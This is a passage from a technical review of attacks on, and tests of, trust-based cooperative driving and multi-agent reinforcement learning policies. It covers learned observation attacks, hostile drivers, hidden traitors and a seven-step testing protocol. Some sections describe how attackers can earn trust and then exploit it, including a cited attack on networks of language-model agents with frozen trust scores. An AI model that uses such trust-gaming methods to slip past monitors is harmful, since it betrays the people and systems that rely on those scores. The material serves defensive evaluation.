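| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 96.0 | 99.2 | – | – |
| 0.03 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 96.3 | 68.0 |
| 0.05 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 95.6 | 48.2 |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61.3 | 38.7 |

Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL's success rate is at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods. This is a relative gain, from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. At the smallest attack limit, IGCARL did slightly worse than several of the earlier methods.

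IGCARL's success rate also rose when ε, the limit on the attack, increased from 0.03 to 0.05. An attacker with the larger limit can do everything that one with the smaller limit can, so its best attack should be at least as harmful. Either the attacker failed to find that attack, or the policies were trained separately for each limit. A success rate against a learned attacker is only an upper bound on the success rate against the worst attack.

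In tests by Wei and colleagues, five attacks per trip cut an ordinary policy's trip completion rate from 100% to 17.8% when ε was 0.03. CARRL withstood the same attack well, but its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 38.7% as ε increased from 0.05 to 0.07.

The two studies do not show whether CARRL is better than IGCARL, because Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL in their comparison and used an attacker that acted less often. The studies also report different results for their shared baseline, DARRL, an earlier method for training against observation attacks. It completed 98.5% of unattacked trips in the first study and 81.7% in the second, although the task, speed limit and traffic density were the same.

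Neither result is much evidence of how a policy would handle a deceptive neighbour. These attackers make small changes to everything the car perceives, whereas a deceptive vehicle can misstate its own position by 40 metres but cannot alter the car's other observations. There is no reason to expect that training a policy to respond similarly to slightly different observations would also make it resist one very large false report.

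### Hostile driving

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker that uses only its own driving. They began with a car that had learned to drive among rule-based vehicles on a simulated highway, then trained an attacker to make it crash. The attacker's reward was:

- 1 if only the victim collided
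- 0.5 if both collided
- −1 if only the attacker collided
- 0 otherwise.

This attacker will accept being in a crash, so it is a useful model of a driver who closes a gap on a merging car. The safety theorem for the trust-based intersection scheme by Ahmad and colleagues rules out such attackers.

The original policy earned less reward among the learned attackers than among rule-based vehicles. Srinivasan and colleagues then trained a new policy against these attackers. Across 100 test runs, it earned more reward and drove for longer than the original. They did not report training another attacker against the new policy, so the new policy may have learned only to avoid one opponent's particular behavior.

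The paper lists among its contributions a drop in the performance of a cooperative multi-agent policy under learned hostile driving, but it gives no figures for this drop. Its reported results are for a single car, and it leaves training the attacker in a multi-agent setting to future work.

### Unknown traitors in a team

In a cooperative team, the hard part is often working out which member to guard against. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game in which each episode starts with a hidden random draw that determines whether there is a traitor and which teammate it is. If there is one, an attacker controls that teammate's actions.

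Some earlier methods prepared for every teammate to be hostile, which made them too cautious. Others chose the policy with the best average result over all possible traitors, without using what the traitor's behaviour revealed during the episode. Li and colleagues have each agent maintain a belief about who the traitor is and act on it:

max over π of E[ min over α of V_θ, given H ]

Here θ identifies the traitor, if there is one, H is everything the agent has observed so far, and V_θ is the expected future reward if θ is correct. The belief serves as a trust score. A neural network learns it from episodes in which the traitor is known, so nobody has to choose the weights for good and bad acts.

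Both sides learn at the same time, but the attacker learns faster, so it stays close to its best response while the team's policy changes slowly. Li and colleagues prove that this process converges under certain assumptions. They also prove that, as an episode gets longer, the policy eventually does at least as well as one that ignores the evidence about who the traitor is. However, like a trust score, the belief cannot identify a traitor that behaves perfectly until the critical moment.

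The experiments used a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, and none involved driving. Under the strongest attack, the method came close to the highest reward possible in each game. It also cooperated about as well as an ordinary policy when there was no traitor.

In the StarCraft battle, a traitor feigned cooperation by advancing as if to help two damaged units that were using a policy without beliefs. The two units retreated, relying on it for cover, and left another weak unit exposed to enemy fire. A vehicle could similarly exploit a merging car by appearing to open a gap.

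In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026), Sun and Wang study what a team can learn while under attack. In their analysis, a fixed group of traitors see the team's plan and may secretly replace their own part of it. The team sees its plan and the outcome but not what the traitors did.

They prove that good outcomes alone are not enough to establish that a policy is secure. Suppose a CAV can merge either ahead of another vehicle or behind it. In one possible world, that vehicle could cause a crash if the CAV merged ahead, and in another, it could do so if the CAV merged behind. If the vehicle never causes a crash over K merges, the record is the same in both worlds, so no learning rule can determine which choice is safe. If each choice that would let the vehicle cause a crash counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss over those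 K merges must be at least K/2 in one of the two worlds.

Learning becomes possible again if the traitors attack about as harmfully as they can. Sun and Wang give a method for this case whose average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, but it relies on a planning step that they do not show how to compute efficiently. A designer can train a simulated attacker to cause as much harm as possible, whereas a fleet operator has to wait for a real attacker to reveal itself. A long record without incidents therefore cannot replace training and testing against an optimised attacker.

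Sun and Wang also show that the team loses nothing by using a fixed rule if the traitors can see its plan, but may need some randomness in its choices if they can't. A CAV that broadcasts its intended manoeuvre makes cooperation easier but gives up the advantage of randomness.

### Why the training can fail

Policies often resist only the kind of attack used to train them. Li and colleagues found that an earlier method designed for perturbed observations withstood them but failed when a teammate's actions changed. Fan and colleagues found that one ordinary policy, TD3, changed its actions less than the other baselines did under small, one-step perturbations, but completed only 5% of trips against their learned attacker at ε = 0.05.

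Training with more attacks does not necessarily help. Wei and colleagues trained a version of CARRL with an attack at every step. It did worse than CARRL in normal traffic and against the five-step attack, probably because it had seen too little normal driving. Under continuous attack, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions than this version but completed slightly fewer trips, so some of CARRL's cars must have neither crashed nor finished the turn in time.

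Without an attack, CARRL's car averaged 11.0 m/s, compared with 13.0 m/s for an ordinary policy that also completed every trip, while IGCARL's car was only about 4% slower than the same kind of policy in its own study. Neither study measured how the surrounding vehicles fared, so a policy could score well in these tests by never yielding or by making everyone behind it wait.

The share of deceivers in training affects how much time a policy loses to unnecessary caution. In the earlier example of a vehicle promising to yield, going first saved two seconds but was worthwhile only if fewer than 1% of promises were false. A policy trained with false promises in 10% of encounters would learn to wait. If only one promise in 10,000 were false on real roads, that policy would lose nearly two seconds at almost every encounter. Designers may need frequent attacks in training to give the policy enough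 examples, but they should then correct for the true rate or let the policy base its choice on evidence about the particular neighbour.

Training can also be unstable, because each side's best policy changes whenever the other side's does. A driving policy may forget how to counter one attack while learning to counter the next. Results can also vary by chance between training runs. In the tests by Wei and colleagues at ε = 0.05, DARRL completed 42% of trips on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for CARRL. Limiting how much the policy's actions can change seems to help, and keeping old attackers in the training mix might too.

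### An attacker that knows its trust score

No published driving study appears to have trained an attacker that can see or infer its own trust score. Abasıkeleş-Turgut's trust-gated attackers monitor their scores but follow a hand-written rule. Li and colleagues come close, since their attacker learns against teammates who form beliefs about it, but the attacker does not see those beliefs, and the paper does not examine whether it learned to manipulate them.

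*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) shows why the gap matters, though it studies networks of language-model agents rather than driving. The agents set trust scores during a warm-up phase and then freeze them. An attacker that answered correctly during the warm-up later succeeded in 61 to 95% of attacks on four of the models, well above its success rate when the agents used no trust scores. Occasional random updates to the scores after the warm-up removed much of this advantage. That attacker also followed a fixed strategy.

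*Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) describes an attacker that learns which of five prepared strategies to use against a network of connected devices. One strategy is to copy the behaviour of the most trusted devices. *Counter-Empirical Attacking based on Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Time-Relevant Scoring System* (2023) trains both an attacker and a scoring system, in alternating rounds. Later versions of the scoring system gave less reward to every version of the attacker, including the older ones. Comparing versions of a driving policy in the same way would show whether later ones had forgotten how to handle earlier attacks.

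To train such an attacker for cooperative driving, a designer would first have to let it observe the trust score and the trust threshold. In a scheme like Trust-MARL, where each CAV keeps its own scores, the attacker would need one score for each neighbour. If the scores are private, the designer could give the attacker a memory of its own actions and its neighbours' reactions, from which it could learn to estimate the scores.

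The reward should cover what the attacker gains while others trust it. One simple version is

r_adv = g if T ≥ threshold, and 0 otherwise

where T is the attacker's score with the CAV it is dealing with and g is its gain, such as the time it saves or the delay it causes. Rewarding every collision equally could instead produce an attacker that rams other cars, which works whether or not they trust it. To measure what trust adds, a designer could repeat each run with the attacker's score held below the threshold and compare the harm.

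Episodes would also have to be long enough for the attacker to benefit from earning trust first. The two left-turn studies use trips of at most 30 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. At ten steps a second, that factor would reduce a gain one minute away to 0.99^600, or about 0.2%, of its full value, so the attacker would have almost no reason to spend a minute earning trust. With a factor of 0.9999, the gain would keep 94% of its value.

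The traffic should also include cars with noisy sensors and honest but erratic drivers, such as people who brake for debris, react late or change their minds. Otherwise the policy could learn that any unhelpful act indicates an attack. Some honest vehicles should lose trust because an attacker has framed them, so that the policy learns not to treat a low score as proof of deception. The designer could train the trust rule at the same time, since a policy that relies on an easily manipulated score may only learn to ignore the score.

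Trust-MARL would be a good first test because its published formula already gives an effective attack, in which a vehicle cooperates once before each defection. If a trained attacker did not find that strategy or a better one, its training would be too weak to test the defence.

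## Testing a defended scheme

A trust scheme can pass its tests without resisting attacks well if its designers chose a weak attacker, adjusted the thresholds until the results looked good, or put less effort into the methods they compared it with. These mistakes are hard to spot in finished results, so the order of the tests matters.

### A test in seven steps

1. Fix the attacker model. Write down its aim, powers, knowledge and number of accomplices. Designers who leave this until later can quietly drop the attacks that beat their scheme.
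2. Measure the undefended scheme with and without an attack, then do the same for vehicles that don't cooperate at all. Without the undefended results, a weak attack looks like a strong defence. The non-cooperating vehicles show whether cooperation is still worth having under attack.
3. Tune every method equally. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tuned three settings that the HTEMD paper leaves open. This raised the chance that HTEMD scored a random attacker below a random honest vehicle from 63 to 85%. With untuned settings, CREST's lead would have looked much larger than it was.
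4. Freeze the thresholds, then use new random seeds for the final runs, as CREST's protocol, registered in advance, required. A threshold adjusted for each attack works only if the operator knows which attack is coming.
5. Run fixed attacks, such as on-off lying, false ratings, Sybil identities and the framing of honest vehicles, and include honest cars with faulty sensors. Fixed attacks show which weakness caused a failure, and other researchers can repeat them. A designer who skips them also has no way to tell whether a trained attacker is any good.
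6. Train an attacker against the finished defence. It should do at least as much harm as the worst fixed attack, and it needs retraining whenever the defence changes. Otherwise the scheme may only have learned to resist a familiar list of attacks.
7. Increase the attacker share until the scheme breaks. A test of IPEK that stopped at 25% attackers would have missed its breakdown at about a third. The size of the lies needs a sweep too, because the largest lie is not always the most harmful.

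### Why recorded messages cannot show traffic effects

Recorded messages make it easy to compare detectors, because every detector receives the same input. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) provides message logs from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg. The logs cover five ways of falsifying a position, three proportions of attackers and three traffic densities, with five random seeds for each combination. A separate file gives the true positions, so researchers can check whether a detector classified each message correctly.

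Each simulation lasts only 100 seconds, which is too short for many trust schemes. IPEK needs three 50-second updates to revoke a vehicle, so the simulation would end first. Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly evaluate trust over time without major changes, because trust schemes often do not classify individual messages.

The 2026 version, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks in city and highway traffic around Ingolstadt. It adds sensor errors, three driving styles and certificate changes. The test data come from a different area than the training data, so a detector cannot do well by memorising local roads. The two-hour test recordings cover only light traffic at 2 a.m., and those from 7 a.m. last five minutes. The attacker share is always 20%, so finding the share at which a scheme fails would require new data from the public generator.

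The labels also suit trust schemes poorly. NextGen marks a message as an attack only if its content differs significantly from the truth. A scheme that ignores every message from a vehicle known to be deceptive would therefore be penalised for rejecting the accurate ones.

More fundamentally, the vehicles in a recording cannot react to the detector's decisions. Suppose a false message reports a stopped car ahead. On the road, a CAV that believes the message will brake, and so will the car behind it. In the recording, both cars continue at 30 m/s and keep reporting that speed, whatever the detector decides. The recording can show whether the detector was right, but not whether its decision caused or prevented a collision. The attacker also cannot react to being excluded.

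### Simulators that generate attacks

Kamel, Ansari and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation Framework for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks*, present F2MD, which simulates the whole process from a vehicle's first suspicion to revocation by the Misbehaviour Authority. It can also launch attacks during a run and simulate certificate changes, which helps when testing a scheme that must track a vehicle under several identities.

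*VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023) provides 68 attacks, compared with 20 in F2MD and five in the original VeReMi. Some of them target warnings about emergency braking or intersection collisions. An attacker can also lie at random times and tell the truth in between, but the timing does not depend on the attacker's trust score, so a tester would have to add that dependence.

Ansari and colleagues report that their detectors performed well against 37 of the 68 attacks, compared with 11 for F2MD's detectors and two for VeReMi's. The comparison is unfair to the older tools because their results come from their own publications. VeReMi has only five attacks, so at least 63 of the 68 must count against its detectors even though nobody tested the detectors on them.

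To measure effects on traffic, a tester needs a closed-loop simulation, in which vehicles respond to the messages. The one by Gaber and colleagues takes three to four hours to simulate one hour of traffic. Hirai, Tanaka and colleagues go further in *A Security Evaluation Framework for V2X Communication in Autonomous Driving System* by connecting simulated attacks to a complete self-driving software system.

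| Tool | Attacks | Best use | Main gap for testing trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeReMi | 5 | Comparing detectors | Runs of only 100 seconds |
| VeReMi NextGen | 15 | Comparing trained detectors | Vehicles cannot react |
| F2MD | 20 | Testing reports and revocation | Published tests focus on detection, not driving |
| VASP | 68 | Testing many kinds of false message | Attack timing ignores trust scores |
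| Closed-loop simulation by Gaber and colleagues | 76 | Measuring collisions and close encounters | No trust scheme included |

A sensible approach is to use recordings to discard weak detectors, then spend the computing time on closed-loop tests of the rest.

### Choosing disturbances for a learned policy

If the scheme uses a learned driving policy, there are other disturbances to test besides false messages. For *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on policies from three standard MARL algorithms, using 18 tasks that involved robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. Only two of the tasks involved vehicle platoons, and none used trust scores.

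The study compared 34 training configurations, changing one setting at a time, with five random seeds each. The 13 disturbances included altered observations, altered actions and changes to the environment. Some affected every agent slightly, while others affected a single agent more strongly. The study tested each policy under 27 conditions: one without a disturbance, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after it had ended.

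Performance during a disturbance measures robustness. To measure resilience, the researchers started a new episode from the state the disturbance had left the agents in, then let them continue undisturbed. In a merging test, robustness would be how well traffic flows while a vehicle is lying, and resilience would be how quickly the resulting jam clears after the lying stops.

Under mild disturbances, policies that cooperated better also tended to be more robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Good results in normal traffic are therefore a poor predictor of performance under a serious attack. Policies that were robust to altered actions were not necessarily robust to altered observations, or the reverse. Policies that coped with small errors in every agent also did not necessarily cope with a large error in one. A deceptive vehicle is closer to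 a large error in one agent, so adding a little noise to every car's sensors cannot replace a test with one hostile car.

Training settings had more effect than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks, which is another reason to tune methods equally. Choosing the best settings for each task improved cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. Li and colleagues appear to have chosen those settings using the same measures they reported, so part of the gain may be luck. Testing the chosen settings again with new seeds would show how much of the gain remains.

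### Using bystanders to find failures

Random disturbances can miss rare failures that a trained opponent would find. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses opponents that share the victim's environment but take no part in its task. They influence the victim only through their own movements, without access to its sensors or messages.

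In a highway simulation with three bystanders, the success rate of three victim cars fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with three bystanders, one victim car's success rate fell from 72% to 28%. A trust test should also include the same number of ordinary extra cars, since extra traffic alone could cause some failures.

Bystanders are a useful test for trust schemes because other vehicles may never rate an encounter with them. A bystander could keep its starting score while an honest car that reacts to it loses trust. Peng and colleagues did not test this, but their results show why attackers need retraining. In a StarCraft II battle, a defended policy won 82% of the time, but only 38% after the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

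Retraining the victim can also make it perform worse when it isn't under attack, and testing it only under attack would miss this. In another battle, training against fixed attackers raised the victim's win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95 to 35%.

### What to measure

- Collisions, including those between honest vehicles that never dealt with the attacker.
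- Close encounters, based on true positions and speeds. Gaber and colleagues count each encounter once, at its most dangerous moment, so that one long encounter doesn't look like many. Tests at traffic lights should also count red-light running, which conflict counts can miss.
- Delay for all traffic, including the cars behind a merge.
- Honest vehicles wrongly excluded, with and without an attack. An average of 1% could mean brief mistakes about many cars or the permanent exclusion of a few, so the distribution matters too.
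- Time from an attacker's first harmful act to its exclusion, along with the share of attackers never excluded. An average that covers only the attackers caught can make a poor detector look fast.
- Recovery of both traffic and trust, since trust can take much longer, as it did in the route-guidance simulation by Ka and Ukkusuri.

### How many merges are enough

Suppose a scheme has a collision rate of 2.5% without an attack and 3.5% with one. The number of independent merges needed per condition is approximately

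n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two collision rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Here

n = 7.84 × 0.05815 / 0.0001 ≈ 4,560

Detecting smaller differences requires far more data. Distinguishing a rate of 2.5% from one of 3% would take about 16,800 merges per condition. Even 1,000 independent merges without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

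Merges in the same simulation run are not independent. A crash can block the road for the cars behind it, one car's braking affects the next, and trust scores carry over between merges. One attacker might cause several collisions in one run and none in another.

If a run contains m merges and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the number of merges needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In its densest traffic, Trust-MARL had about 180 merges an hour, or 900 in a five-hour run and 9,000 over ten seeds. With ρ = 0.01, the factor is almost 10, so those 9,000 merges would provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. Distinguishing a 2.5% collision rate from a 3.5% one would then take about 51 five-hour runs per condition. A tester can estimate ρ from pilot runs, or avoid the problem by calculating a collision rate for each run and comparing those rates.

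The number of runs also limits how many comparisons a study can make. Abasıkeleş-Turgut used ten seeds in some of the CREST experiments and realised afterwards that no comparison could have been statistically significant. With ten paired runs, the smallest possible p-value in the chosen test is 0.002, and correcting for 43 comparisons raises it to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Pass criteria

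The numerical limits below are suggestions, not an industry standard. The limit on wrongly excluding vehicles when there is no attack is achievable in simulation, where CREST revoked 0.3% of vehicles.

| What to check | The scheme passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker model | The designers wrote it down before testing, including what the attacker knows about its score and the threshold |
| Tuning | Every method got the same effort, on seeds that the final runs did not use |
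| Thresholds | The same frozen values cover every attack |
| Trained attacker | It trained against the final defence and did at least as much harm as the worst fixed attack |
| Collisions and close encounters | Under the worst attack, neither exceeds the level for non-cooperating vehicles by more than a margin set in advance |
| Delay | Without an attack, the defended scheme keeps at least 80% of the time that undefended cooperation saves |
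| Honest vehicles excluded | The share is at most 1% without an attack and 5% at the highest attacker share that the designers claim to handle |
| Detection | Exclusion times meet a limit set in advance, and the results include attackers never excluded |
| Recovery | Traffic flow and honest vehicles' scores return to 95% of their earlier levels within a time set in advance |
| Breaking point | The tests found it, and it lies above the attacker share that the designers claim to handle |
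| Sample size | The calculation allows for correlation within runs and for the number of comparisons |
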